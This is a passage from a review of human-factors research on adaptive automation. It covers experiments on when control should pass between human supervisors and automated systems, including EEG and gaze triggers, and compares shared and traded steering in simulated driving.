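Other experiments changed the automation at set times to see how alternation affects awareness and workload. O'Hara and Higgins do not count these as adaptive automation, because the changes did not respond to anything about the person or the system. By that standard, the 1996 group that took over at a fixed time is a borderline case. The laboratory called its method "model-based" because earlier results predicted poor monitoring by that point.

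Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, separated the effect of how much the computer does from the effect of switching between levels of automation. As O'Hara and Higgins describe the experiment, students tracked and eliminated moving targets while also doing a monitoring task. Automation of the targeting task switched on a schedule between low, intermediate and high levels, and the researchers compared this with fully manual and fully automatic operation.

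The level of automation had the most influence on targeting, which was best at low levels, and on situation awareness, which was best at intermediate levels. Alternation mainly affected workload and the monitoring task. This fits poorly with the idea that alternation keeps people aware, because a designer could apparently get much of the same awareness from a suitable fixed level.

Jou, Yenn and Yang (2011) found something similar with graduate students shutting down a simulated nuclear reactor. The study compared timetables that differed in how much of the time the system was fully automatic. According to O'Hara and Higgins, more automation generally meant better performance and lower workload, but poorer awareness. So the timetables seem to have changed the balance between these effects without removing the familiar trade-off.

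An experiment by McGarry, Rovira and Parasuraman (2005) gives more support to alternation. In a simulated battle, participants had to identify the most dangerous enemy units and decide which friendly unit should engage each one. The computer gave imperfect help with the information in some segments and with the decision in others. O'Hara and Higgins report that participants made more accurate decisions with the decision aid if they had just finished a segment with only the information aid.

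Some benefit therefore carried over from a period when people had to make the decisions themselves, even though the computer still helped with the information. They may have entered the next segment with a better grasp of the battle, which would make bad advice easier to recognise. If so, a designer might be able to keep a supervisor involved in a task by returning only part of it.

Varied experience may also teach people how the automation works. Ryser (2003) trained operators on a simulated methanol plant, some mainly by hand, some mainly with high automation and some with a degree of automation that varied from trial to trial. The operators with varied training understood the automation's role best. The degree of automation never changed during a trial, so an employer could provide this benefit in training without changing the working system.

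### The cost of switching

In a separate experiment, the laboratory's first to measure whether switching between automated and manual control harmed performance, Parasuraman and colleagues (1992) had 18 people do all three flight tasks by hand for ten minutes, then with one task automated for ten minutes, then all by hand again. The participants repeated this cycle four times. Their performance after returning to manual work did not differ significantly from their performance before the automation, and the pattern was no different in a group of six who worked without automation.

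However, each score covered a full ten minutes. If someone's errors doubled for the first 30 seconds after a handover, a simple average over that period would rise by only 5%. The experiment is good evidence against a lasting drop in performance, but it could easily have missed a brief one. Half a minute can matter a great deal to someone taking over a car or an aircraft.

In another experiment in Morrison's collection, people could hand the joystick task to fully reliable automation for two minutes at a time. They switched between 3 and 10 times in a 20-minute session and performed worse when they switched more often. These results were preliminary, and poor performance may have caused some of the switching, since people who are struggling have more reason to ask for help.

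*Cognitive Aspects and Behavioral Effects of Transitions Between Levels of Automation* (Di Nocera, 2007) looked at shorter intervals using the video game Tetris, in which players turn and position falling blocks to complete rows. The automation was a grey "ghost" block showing where the falling piece would land. Twenty people played at three speeds. After one or three minutes, the ghost block appeared, disappeared or stayed as it was, and the experimenters compared the next minute of play with play in which nothing had changed.

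After the ghost block appeared, players did better at the fastest speed but worse at the slowest. Di Nocera's explanation is that players settle into a way of doing the task, and even a useful change makes them abandon it and develop another. The help outweighed this disruption at high speed but not at low speed, when players hardly needed it.

O'Hara and Higgins, describing what appears to be the same experiment, report that both gaining and losing the ghost block disrupted people's mental rotation of the blocks. They also report that at the slowest speed, people did better after losing the ghost block than after gaining it, which is mildly encouraging for a design that returns work during quiet periods. An eye-movement measure was consistent with this, showing a significantly higher workload after the loss of the ghost block only at the fastest speed.

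The evidence on switching during busy periods is mixed. Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2011, also reviewed by O'Hara and Higgins) had students carry out reconnaissance with a simulated ground robot. Higher automation helped at every level of demand, but switching hurt performance when demand was high. The researchers suggested that the changes distracted people who were already busy. In the Tetris experiment, the help outweighed the disruption at high speed, perhaps because a ghost block is quicker to understand than the state of a half-finished reconnaissance mission.

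The time spent in one arrangement also mattered. In Di Nocera's experiment, gaining the ghost block gave a general advantage after one minute of unaided play but not after three. If three minutes are enough to make a change harder to adjust to, these short sessions may understate the difficulty for a supervisor who has been watching the same automation for hours.

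## Laboratory experiments on what should trigger a change of control

The engine-gauge experiments returned the task to people at a fixed time or after a single check of their performance. A working system would have to decide repeatedly when to return it, for supervisors whose attention fades at different rates. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, sorted the possible triggers into five groups: critical events, the operator's measured performance, signals from the operator's body, computer models of the operator, and combinations of these. Experimenters have also used the amount of work on hand and the operator's request as triggers.

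### What the experiments compare

Many of these experiments compare adaptive automation only with no automation. Without a fixed-automation group, researchers cannot tell whether a benefit came from adapting the automation or simply from having it. O'Hara and Higgins make this objection to several of the studies they review.

Another check uses yoked controls, participants who get exactly the switches that someone else's behaviour or brain activity triggered, regardless of their own state. If they do as well as the people who triggered the switches, the switching may have helped, but matching it to the person did not.

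Most of the experiments test ways to help people who have too much to do. Success at this is weak evidence that a system can re-engage a supervisor who has too little to do.

### Critical events

A critical-event trigger changes the division of work when something specific happens in the outside world. Prinzel (2002), in *Research on Hazardous States of Awareness and Physiological Factors in Aerospace Operations*, describes a ground-collision system then under test on the F-16D fighter. It warned the pilot about terrain ahead. If the pilot did not turn away in time, the system flew the aircraft clear and returned control with the message "You got it".

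The best case for this kind of trigger comes from aborted take-offs. When a warning comes on as an aircraft gathers speed, the crew has moments to decide whether to stop. Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999) showed mathematically that whether the pilot or the automation should make that decision depends on the airspeed, the reliability of the warning and the pilot's response time. According to Prinzel, they also found fewer errors when control over the decision passed between the pilot and the automation.

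However, the designer has to foresee the event, and the trigger does not depend on how the person is coping. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser, 2009) lists both limitations. The second matters more here because a supervisor's attention can drift when no external event occurs.

### Measured performance

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser tested a performance trigger instead. Their participants used a drone and a ground robot in simulated reconnaissance missions that each lasted about five minutes. They had six seconds to identify each target the drone found. They also had to steer the robot past obstacles, answer radio messages and press a key whenever an icon moved on a map.

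In one condition, people did everything themselves. In another, the computer always identified the drone's targets. In the adaptive condition, the computer identified targets only if the person's detection of map changes had fallen below a set level. People noticed more map changes and reported less workload with the adaptive aid than with the permanent one. Their awareness of the situation was better with either aid than with none, but did not differ between the two.

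This experiment is stronger than most because it included a fixed-automation condition. Oddly, people found the work lighter when the aid was on part of the time than when it was always on. Perhaps they made better use of an aid that arrived when they were struggling. But the experiment had no yoked controls, so an aid that came on at arbitrary times might have had the same effect.

Calhoun and colleagues (2011, 2012) also compared performance-triggered automation with fixed automation, in two experiments on supervising several drones. O'Hara and Higgins report that people analysed images better with the adaptive version in both experiments. They also rated their workload as lower with it in the first experiment, but the difference in the second was not significant.

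A performance trigger cannot act until performance has dropped. It also needs behavior to measure, and a person watching reliable automation does very little. The 1996 gauge experiment could score people's monitoring because the computer kept missing malfunctions. A real system that fails once a year would need planted faults or a side task to produce such a score.

Kaber and colleagues (2005) had students do simulated air traffic control and, as a side task, watch a gauge when they had attention to spare. The system treated poor performance on the gauge as a sign of overload and automated part of the traffic work; when the students did well, it returned the work to them. The automation helped more when it gathered information or carried out actions than when it analysed the traffic or made decisions.

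A bored supervisor might neglect the gauge too. The system would then take away even more work when that person needs more to do.

### Task load

A system can change control based on the amount of work, without measuring the person. De Visser and Parasuraman (2011) had students look for targets in a realistic simulation of several unmanned vehicles. The adaptive aid came on only when they had many vehicles to control. O'Hara and Higgins report that people with the adaptive aid detected targets no better than with a permanent aid or none, but had better situation awareness, lower workload and more confidence in themselves, and trusted the automation slightly more.

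Cosenzo and colleagues (2010) used the number of targets on the display as the trigger and got more mixed results. When the number rose, people's detection of threats declined less with adaptive automation than with fixed automation, but people with no automation declined no more than the adaptive group. When the number fell, the adaptive group did better than both other groups. The type of automation had no significant effect on workload.

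Some of the inconsistency may come from aids that did not suit the task. Taylor and colleagues (2013) had students drive a simulated ground vehicle while looking for threats and for changes on a map. Adaptive automation worked better than fixed automation when it supported the kind of thinking that the busy task required. When it supported something else, it helped much less and sometimes increased the students' workload.

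A task-load trigger could also return work to the controller during quiet periods. It would be cheap because it needs no sensors on the person, but it would treat an alert controller and a drowsy one the same way if both were handling the same six aircraft.

### A loop driven by brain waves

In 1995, Alan Pope and colleagues at NASA reported a system that used brain activity to decide who should do a task. Electrodes on the scalp recorded an electroencephalogram, or EEG, which picks up the brain's electrical rhythms. Software then measured the power, or strength, of the signal in three frequency bands. Beta waves (roughly 13 to 22 cycles per second) are prominent in an alert person doing demanding work. Alpha waves (8 to 13) are stronger in someone awake but less alert, and theta waves (4 to 8) dominate in drowsiness. The team combined them into an engagement index:

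engagement index = beta power / (alpha power + theta power).

The index rises as beta grows relative to the slower alpha and theta rhythms. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues later multiplied the ratio by 20 in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, which gave values between about 2 and 20. For example, if beta made up 24% of the total power and alpha and theta 30% each, the index would be 20 × 24/60 = 8.

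A single instant of EEG is too noisy to use, so the software calculates the index over a moving window. Bailey and colleagues' version used the latest 20 seconds of data and updated the index every 2 seconds.

The index then determined whether the person or the computer did a joystick tracking task like the one in the gauge experiments. The computer gave the person the task when engagement fell and took it back when engagement rose. Engineers call this negative feedback because each change pushes engagement back towards the middle. Unlike most adaptive systems, this one was designed to address underload as well as overload.

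At first the software checked only whether the index had just risen or fallen. Later versions compared it with the person's own average over a baseline period, because brain signals differ considerably between people.

Pope, Frederick Freeman, Lawrence Prinzel, Mark Scerbo and others compared the loop, which used negative feedback, with a reversed version that used positive feedback. The reversed version gave the task to people who were already engaged and took it from people who were not. In several experiments, people tracked better under negative feedback. But the reversed version was designed to push people to extremes, so these results do not show that the brain-driven loop would work better than ordinary automation.

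The length of the time window used to calculate the index also affected switching and tracking. Prinzel reports that, in an experiment with 14 students, the task switched an average of 42.4 times with a 4-second window and 15.9 times with a 20-second window. Average tracking error was 13.1 with the short window and 17.9 with the long one, so people tracked better when the task switched more often.

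Frequent switching might therefore help even without a brain signal to trigger it. In another NASA experiment, nine people performed a tracking task best when control switched between them and the automation on a fixed 15-second cycle, compared with 30 or 60 seconds. They also rated the 15-second cycle as the most work, and their brain responses just after each switch suggested that they had less attention to spare.

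### Switches borrowed from someone else

The NASA group used yoked controls to find out whether the brain signal mattered, and got different answers on different tasks.

In one experiment, forty people, apparently ten in each of four groups, watched pairs of lines flash on a screen for 40 minutes. They pressed a key when the lines were slightly taller than usual, which happened about once a minute. EEG readings controlled how often the lines appeared. Under negative feedback, falling engagement raised the rate to 60 pairs a minute and rising engagement lowered it to 6. People in this condition kept up their performance throughout, while those under positive feedback got worse. But the yoked controls, who saw rates set by someone else's EEG, did as well as the people whose own EEG set the rate.

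The benefit evidently did not depend on whose brain activity produced the pattern of changes, and the changes may not have caused it. The negative-feedback groups may have had an easier task, because they saw fewer pairs per minute on average than the positive-feedback groups in the last three-quarters of the session.

In the other experiment, 36 people in three groups did a joystick tracking task. The computer switched control of the task according to each person's own EEG, another person's EEG or a random sequence, depending on the group. Under negative feedback, people whose own EEG controlled the switches tracked more accurately and reported less workload than either of the other groups. This is the best evidence that the timing of the switches can itself help, at least for a task that a person can take over immediately.

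Bailey and colleagues then tested the loop on a harder problem, in which students did the three tasks from the gauge experiments and again backed up a computer that sometimes missed malfunctions. For half the students, their own EEG switched control of the tracking task. Each of the others was yoked to one of these students and got the same switches. Four people were excluded, leaving 36. The students whose own EEG triggered the switches caught 87% of the malfunctions the computer missed and the yoked group caught 77%, but the difference was not significant. The groups also did not differ significantly in tracking, fuel management or workload.

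The study may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Or keeping people busy with a joystick may do little to improve their attention to the gauges.

One result hinted at a benefit. People whose questionnaire answers suggested complacency about automation remembered the surrounding displays poorly if they were yoked, but not if their own EEG controlled the switches. The researchers tested many effects, so this one needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

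### Brain, heart and eyes together

Wilson and Russell (2007) combined EEG with heart activity and eye movements to detect overload. Their participants controlled four simulated drones and had to find and choose targets to bomb. When the signals passed a threshold, the system slowed the targets and made messages about the drones easier to reach. O'Hara and Higgins report that performance improved by 50% with the aid.

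Wilson and Russell compared their aid with unaided work and also with the same aid given at random times, though critics say they made only the first comparison. The randomly timed aid helped significantly less, which supports the timing of the aid, much as yoked controls would. A permanent aid might still have done as well. The aid slowed the targets, which made the job easier instead of reassigning it, and its purpose was to relieve overload.

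Researchers have since tried a brain-signal trigger with professional air traffic controllers. Others propose detecting particular failures of awareness. The review *Physiological sensing for situational awareness* describes a drone-surveillance system that would highlight targets when the operator looked at them less and showed weak neural engagement. The system is an illustration, with no experimental results to support it.

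### Where the driver is looking

Gaze is easier to interpret than brain waves because it shows directly whether a driver is looking at the road or at something else, such as a CD player. *Adaptive automation: automatically (dis)engaging automation during visually distracted driving* (Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter, 2018) used gaze to compare two opposite responses to distraction.

Thirty-one people drove a simulated car at a constant 70 km/h on an empty road. Six times during each drive of about six minutes, a beep signalled them to change a CD, which required looking away from the screen. In the "backup" condition, people steered by hand, and the automation took over once they had looked away for 1.5 seconds. In the "forced" condition, the automation steered, and people had to take over once they had looked away for 1.5 seconds. Both systems switched back after the driver had looked at the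 screen for 4.5 seconds. In a third condition, people steered by hand throughout.

| Median result | Manual | Backup | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from lane centre, whole drive | 0.54 m | 0.33 m | 0.18 m |
| Average distance from lane centre, manual steering only | 0.55 m | 0.42 m | 0.71 m |
| Largest distance from lane centre | 2.49 m | 1.67 m | 3.14 m |
| Workload rating (0–100%) | 46.7% | 31.7% | 46.7% |
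| People who preferred it (a count, not a median) | 8 | 22 | 1 |

The forced condition looks best on the first measure only because the automation steered 76% of the time. When people had to steer, they did worse than in either of the other conditions. This resembles the trade-off between routine performance and performance after a failure.

The result suggests that giving supervisors the task to regain their attention can be dangerous, because at the moment of handover they are looking elsewhere and do not know where the car is in its lane. The simulator probably exaggerated the danger, since its steering wheel did not turn with the automated steering and the car could jerk when control returned. The experimenters had also told participants to look away, so participants could not learn from the handover to stop doing so.

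The backup condition worked better, but people looked away more when they knew the automation would back them up. This did no harm in the experiment because the automated steering never failed. With less reliable steering, the backup would have given people a new way to become complacent.

### The operator's own request

Adaptable automation lets the operator decide when to change the level of automation, so the system doesn't have to detect the operator's mental state. Kidwell and colleagues (2012) compared it with adaptive automation in a study of students who supervised several autonomous vehicles, analysing images, detecting targets and planning routes. The automation had three levels, and either the student chose the level or the system changed it according to the student's performance. O'Hara and Higgins report that the students performed better and felt more confident when they chose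 the level, but their workload was higher.

Bailey and colleagues found the extra workload but not the better performance. In their second experiment, people could press a key to automate the tracking task for 10 seconds, while yoked controls got the same switches to automation without asking for them.

| Average result | Own EEG triggers switches | Yoked to EEG group | Operator requests switches | Yoked to request group |
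|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed malfunctions caught | 87% | 77% | 89% | 82% |
| Displays recalled correctly | 68% | 61% | 64% | 71% |
| Fuel management error | 160 | 146 | 183 | 128 |
| Workload rating (0–100) | 58.6 | 63.3 | 73.5 | 60.5 |

People who had to request the automation managed the fuel significantly worse than their yoked controls and reported significantly higher workload. Bailey and colleagues concluded that deciding when to ask for help had become an extra task. Only workload differed significantly between the EEG group and the request group.

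The design may have put operator control at a disadvantage. Automated spells in the EEG experiment lasted ten seconds on average, and nobody would choose to use an autopilot that way. Most people left the tracking automated only about 7% of the time. O'Hara and Higgins mention no such limit for Kidwell's students, and its absence may partly explain why choosing helped them.

Some designs let both the person and the system change the automation. Li and colleagues (2013) had students move a simulated robot arm with automation that changed when the student adjusted it or when performance dropped, and the student could override the system. This combination generally led to better performance and lower workload than fixed automation or either trigger alone.

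In a NASA experiment on monitoring side tasks, the best arrangement let the computer take over a task and let the person decide when to take it back. While the computer had the task, 6.1% of people's responses were accidental under this arrangement, compared with 9.4% when the computer controlled changes in both directions. But Prinzel notes that this arrangement also used more automation, which may explain much of the gain.

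Leaving supervisors to decide when to take work back from the automation is a serious weakness if they are complacent. Like the controllers in Willems and Truitt's simulations, they may not realise that anything is wrong, and so will not ask for the work back.

### Which states come before a missed failure

Designers who base a trigger on a supervisor's mental state assume that the state predicts how the supervisor will cope when the automation fails. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested that assumption with 204 students in simulated air traffic control.

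For half of the students, the computer highlighted pairs of aircraft that might conflict. For the other half, it resolved the conflicts itself. Each version missed 6 of 30 conflicts, and the students had to find and resolve those 6 themselves. Every three minutes, the simulation paused and the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10.

Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it had missed. Across both groups, a student's odds of resolving the next missed conflict were 1.75 times lower when their workload was one point above their own average, and 1.40 times lower when their fatigue was. The odds were 1.36 times higher when trust was higher than usual, perhaps because students trusted the automation more once they had learned where it failed.

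Engagement did not predict performance across the two groups. In the higher-automation group alone, students who were generally more engaged than others responded faster, by 3.39 seconds for each point of self-rated engagement. These results give only limited support for triggering a change of control when a person disengages, as the NASA loop does, although self-rated engagement is not the same as an EEG index.

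The results also conflict with an experiment that Griffiths and colleagues published in 2022 using the same higher-automation condition. In that experiment, increased trust was associated with slower responses, and increased fatigue with faster ones among people who were not very tired. Workload made no difference. A trigger based on the 2022 findings would therefore have needed redesigning to fit the results published three years later.

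Taken at face value, the 2025 findings suggest returning less work to tired or busy people. They provide little evidence about supervisors who have almost nothing to do, because these students were also accepting and handing off aircraft throughout.

### Most signals can be false

Even if disengagement is the right thing to detect, a fairly accurate detector can be wrong most of the times it triggers. Suppose that a supervisor is disengaged 10% of the time, and that a detector triggers in 85% of disengaged moments (its sensitivity) and does not trigger in 85% of engaged ones (its specificity). These numbers are invented, but that accuracy would be respectable.

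Out of 1,000 checks, the supervisor is disengaged in 100 and engaged in 900. The detector signals correctly in 85 of the 100 and mistakenly in 135 of the 900 (15%), so 135 of its 220 signals, or about 61%, are false. False signals outnumber true ones because the supervisor is engaged far more often than disengaged. With 95% sensitivity and specificity, 45 of 140 signals, or about 32%, would still be false.

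The harm from a false signal depends on what the signal triggers. A flashed message only draws a glance, but handing over a group of aircraft interrupts a controller who was already paying attention and adds an unnecessary handover.

Waiting for a second signal would help if the errors were independent, but they are not, because successive readings from a moving window overlap. With a 20-second window updated every 2 seconds, successive readings share 18 seconds of data, so a burst of noise that causes one false signal is likely to cause several. If the errors were independent, the detector would signal twice in about 72 of the 100 disengaged cases and 20 of the 900 engaged ones. Only about 22% of its interventions would then be false, but it would miss 28 disengaged cases instead of 15.

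### Switching back and forth

A measurement that hovers around a threshold can also make control switch back and forth rapidly. Suppose a system returns a task to the person when the engagement index drops below 8 and takes it back when the index rises above 8. Readings of 7.9, 8.1, 7.8, 8.2 and 7.9, two seconds apart, would make the task change hands four times in eight seconds, though the person's state had barely changed. O'Hara and Higgins warn that body signals are especially prone to this because they can rise and fall quickly. They compare it with "chattering" alarms, which turn on and off as a reading crosses their limit.

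One remedy, which Taylor and colleagues recommended, is to wait briefly to see whether a new state lasts before changing the automation. The driving experiment did this with its 1.5-second and 4.5-second rules. But some drivers glanced back and forth so quickly that they never looked away for 1.5 seconds, and the system did not respond to their distraction.

Another is to use two thresholds, as a thermostat does. The system might return the task when the index falls below 7 and take it back only when the index rises above 9. None of the five readings above would then cause a switch. The drawback is that a person whose index settles at 7.5 stays in whichever arrangement came last, even if the other would suit them better.

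A designer can also set a minimum time for each arrangement, but O'Hara and Higgins found no research that establishes how long it should be. The NASA finding that people tracked better with more switches does not establish this either, because someone taking over a joystick task needs to know almost nothing about what happened earlier. An air traffic controller who is given six aircraft could have them taken away again before working out what they are doing.

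## Experiments on shared control

A system that hands over a whole task at a time risks switching control rapidly between the human and the machine. In shared control, the human and the machine act at the same time, so a designer can raise or lower the machine's share gradually.

Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020), in *Who's the Boss?*, compared shared control with two ways of handing over the steering of a car. With the "autopilot", the driver pressed a button to take over. With the "active safety" system, the automation took over when it predicted a collision. In shared control, drivers took more of the steering by tensing their muscles and gave it up by relaxing them.

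In traded control, a person and a machine take turns at a task. The adaptive systems in the laboratory experiments on triggers mostly worked this way. The supervisor learns what the machine is doing by watching it or reading a display. A driver who shares control can also feel what the machine is doing through the steering wheel. A system that only gives warnings doesn't count as shared control, because the driver still does all the steering.

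### How steering guidance works

A steering guidance system locates the lane. It then predicts where the car will be up to about a second later and calculates the wheel angle that would keep the car on its target path. A motor turns the wheel towards that angle, pushing harder the further the wheel is from it. The driver feels the push and can follow it or resist.

A simple model treats both the motor and the driver's arms as springs. Let w be the actual angle of the wheel, d the angle the driver wants and m the angle the computer has calculated. D and M are the stiffnesses of the two springs. The total torque, or turning force, on the wheel is

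D(d − w) + M(m − w).

The wheel settles where the two parts cancel out, which is at

w = (Dd + Mm) / (D + M).

This is an average of the two angles, weighted by stiffness, so the machine's share is M/(D + M). The model leaves out friction and forces from the road. The table uses invented stiffnesses. In it, the driver wants to turn the wheel 10° to avoid something the computer has not detected, and the computer's target is 0°.

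| Driver's stiffness | Machine's stiffness | Machine's share | Resulting wheel angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 10° |
| 1 | 0.25 | 20% | 8° |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 5° |
| 1 | 4 | 80% | 2° |
| 4 | 1 | 20% | 8° |

In the last row, the driver has tensed up and regained most of the control. But a stiff enough motor will overpower any driver, making the system fully automatic. Choosing the stiffness is difficult for the designer because stiffer guidance helps more when the computer is right but is harder to overpower when the computer is wrong.

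Shen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Racing Coach*, built a system for teaching race driving that ranges from full computer control to full driver control. At the highest setting, 100, the motor steers and also cancels out the driver's torque, so the driver has no effect on the wheel. This cancelling fades as the setting falls to 60. Below 60 the guidance weakens too, although at 35 the computer can still get round the track alone if the driver doesn't interfere. Below 35 it struggles to do so, and at zero the driver feels only the simulated pull of the road.

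The term "shared control" covers both systems that need the driver and systems that would perform nearly as well without one. Drivers have much more opportunity to stop contributing in the second kind.

### The case for continuous involvement

Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, argued that sharing the steering through haptic forces (those felt through touch) could avoid many familiar problems of automation. They wanted people to stay in control as the machine's authority shifted smoothly, to interact with the machine continuously and get continuous feedback about its limits, and to perform better or work less hard as a result. Designers usually implement adaptive automation as an on-off switch, which meets few of these aims.

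They argue that when the automation fails, a driver who is already holding the wheel and can feel which way the machine is steering should notice the mistake sooner and correct it faster than one who has to interpret an alarm. The driver can also react partly by reflex.

Abbink and colleagues acknowledged that this was a hypothesis. Experiments had shown that shared control improved steering and reduced effort, but mostly in comparison with unaided driving, so they gave little evidence about whether it works better than ordinary automation. Abbink and colleagues called for research on overreliance and skill retention, which had received little attention.

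Using shared control to keep people engaged is also in some tension with using it to reduce their workload. Inagaki classes lane-keeping torque as "relief", a form of sharing meant to lighten the person's burden, but lightening it too much would leave the person with too little to do.

### Switching the guidance off

Researchers at Delft University of Technology tested what happens when people lose guidance they have been relying on. Thirty-two people drove a simulated car at a constant 100 km/h along an empty, winding road, once with no guidance and once with each of four kinds. Two kinds acted only when the system predicted that the car would stray more than half a metre from the lane centre. One stopped pushing as soon as the car was back inside that band, while the other continued until the predicted error was within 0.1 m. The other two kinds were always on, one at normal strength and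 one at double strength.

Each drive lasted a little over seven minutes. Near the end, the researchers switched off the guidance without warning, just before a curve. Participants knew that the system might shut down but not when.

| Average result | No guidance | Acts beyond 0.5 m | Acts beyond 0.5 m, guides back to 0.1 m | Always on | Always on, double strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical distance from lane centre before shutdown | 0.23 m | 0.21 m | 0.19 m | 0.16 m | 0.14 m |
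| Largest distance before shutdown | 0.77 m | 0.60 m | 0.55 m | 0.59 m | 0.55 m |
| Largest distance in an earlier, matching curve | 0.44 m | 0.42 m | 0.37 m | 0.34 m | 0.27 m |
| Largest distance in the curve after shutdown | 0.46 m | 0.46 m | 0.48 m | 0.56 m | 0.68 m |
| Workload rating (0–100) | 35 | 33 | 30 | 28 | 24 |
| Satisfaction (−2 to +2) | 0.50 | −0.01 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.30 |

Before the shutdown, guidance that was always on kept the car closer to the centre than guidance that acted only beyond the band. All four kinds prevented large errors about equally well. After the shutdown, drivers who had used the double-strength guidance strayed significantly further than those who had driven unaided or with either band system. With normal-strength guidance, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant. This is another example of the lumberjack effect, here in a system where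 the driver held the wheel throughout.

The researchers pointed out that the effect soon passed, and that even after drivers lost the strong guidance, their smallest margin before crossing a lane line averaged 3.7 seconds, compared with about 2.5 seconds in an ordinary unaided drive. That comparison makes the guidance look better than it should, because the first figure covers about 14 seconds of driving and the second covers more than six minutes. In the same curve, unaided drivers kept a margin of 5.2 seconds.

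The swerving isn't good evidence of inattention, though. Drivers who had been resisting an always-on system before its guidance stopped tended to veer towards the inside of the curve in the next three seconds, apparently because they were still pushing against a force that was gone. A fully attentive driver could make this error, much as someone leaning on a door stumbles when it opens.

### When the automation steers the wrong way

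In a 2008 experiment by Flemisch and colleagues, a simulated sensor failed just before a curve without alerting the driver. Drivers who had been sharing control with the automation stayed in their lane, while everyone who had been supervising full automation went off the road.

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, gave 24 drivers a more demanding task in a virtual-reality simulator. The drivers repeatedly overtook slower traffic on a two-way road, in four drives with shared steering and four with traded steering. A computer fixed the speed at 50 km/h. Under traded control, even a light torque from the driver shut off the automated steering, which returned gradually after the driver had let up for a second. In every drive, the automation at some point steered towards a motorcyclist without warning.

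Drivers reacted much faster under shared control than under traded control, by 1.33 standard deviations. The gap may partly reflect how George and colleagues defined a reaction. They timed it to when the driver's torque first opposed the machine's under shared control, but to when the driver took authority under traded control. Time to collision, which measures how close the car came to hitting the motorcyclist, does not depend on this definition. It was also better under shared control, but by only about a third of a standard deviation.

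Shared control did not reduce conflict between driver and machine over the steering. Drivers also felt more in control on drives where they reacted more slowly.

Both experiments support the claim that people correct a steering failure sooner when they are already steering. But the drivers in George and colleagues' experiment had no reason to stop watching, because each drive lasted less than two minutes, every automated drive contained a failure, and they had been told that the automation might cause collisions. George and colleagues treat the results as a trial of their evaluation method and do not generalise from them.

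### Warning, resisting and overriding

Shared control can also fail when the machine is right and the driver ignores it. In *Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change*, Itoh and Inagaki (2012) studied drivers who were about to change lanes into a vehicle hidden in their blind spot. One system sounded an alert. Another made the wheel harder to turn, though drivers could still turn it. A third cancelled the driver's steering and kept the car in its lane.

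Overriding the driver prevented collisions more effectively than stiffening the wheel, and drivers found it as acceptable as the stiffer wheel or the alert. In results published in 2014, the stiffer wheel and the alert were almost equally effective at preventing collisions. Feeling the wheel resist evidently did not make drivers much more likely to respond than an alert did. Perhaps drivers who could see no vehicle mistook the resistance for a fault, or had already committed to the turn.

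Itoh and Inagaki's results count against the principle that the person should always have the final say. However, a computer that overrides the driver is only as reliable as its sensors. A driver swerving around a child the computer has not detected needs to be able to overrule the computer.

### The dispute over sharing and trading

Abbink later defended shared control in a debate that began in the classroom and was published as *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022). The three agreed on six pitfalls of automation: loss of awareness, loss of skill, workload that is too low or suddenly too high, riskier behaviour, overuse and underuse. They disagreed about whether shared control avoids them.

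Abbink blamed the pitfalls on trading control rather than on automation itself. He argued that traded control suits aviation because pilots are highly trained and usually have time to react, whereas a driver may have only a second or two. Someone who continuously feels the machine steering can learn where it goes wrong. He would accept traded control once manufacturers took responsibility for what the car did, but thought that until then a driver who is liable for the steering should take part in it.

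De Winter replied that shared control brings back the same pitfalls for small gains. Melman, de Winter and Abbink (2017), in *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?*, had found that drivers with guidance stayed only slightly closer to the lane centre (0.074 m away on average, against 0.087 m without it) but drove faster (113.3 km/h, against 105.7 km/h). Drivers may also be unsure whether the system is on, because the forces can be too faint to feel. A computer cannot always predict what a driver intends, so the driver and the guidance will sometimes steer against each other, and some drivers will respond by switching the guidance off.

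Using collision rates from a simulator experiment on swerving around a pedestrian, he estimated the outcome of 1,000 hypothetical emergencies in which the automation steered correctly 99% of the time and into oncoming traffic the other 1%. He expected 10 collisions if the automation had full control, 55 with strong shared guidance and 228 with weak guidance, because drivers who shared the steering prevented some of the automation's rare errors but spoiled many of its correct manoeuvres.

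The calculation is a good argument for automatic emergency manoeuvres. It is less relevant to supervising a car for an hour, because it covers only emergencies and omits any mistakes the automation makes in ordinary driving. Abbink wanted to exclude emergency systems from the debate because they act at the last moment, when a driver could not. De Winter thought this was a convenient way to dismiss the best counterexample.

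The speeding is a more serious objection to the idea that involvement keeps people careful, since these drivers were holding the wheel throughout. Designers can address it, however, since drivers in the same experiment did not speed up when the guidance faded away above a set speed.

Petermeijer, the referee, thought each side had picked the evidence that suited it. He proposed trading control in simple surroundings, where the car can give the driver plenty of notice to take over, and sharing it where failures are harder to foresee. That seems reasonable, but his graph of performance against the complexity of the surroundings was hypothetical. He also described one of the few direct comparisons, a test-track experiment in which an automated car steered too close to a parked one. Drivers preferred correcting the car under shared control to taking over completely, although correcting it meant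 pushing against the wheel.

### Skill and longer use

Abbink expected continuous involvement to preserve skill. De Winter pointed to research suggesting that physically guiding people through a movement does not help them learn it and may hold them back. Neither had evidence from drivers who had used shared control for years.

Shen and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. They trained people to drive a simulated racing circuit with full assistance, with no assistance, or with assistance that faded as their performance improved. The group whose assistance faded became faster and more consistent than either of the others. If this carries over to ordinary driving, guidance that never fades is a poor way to build skill, even though the learner's hands are on the wheel. But the participants were learning a new skill, and experienced drivers might retain a skill under conditions that would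 not have taught it to them.

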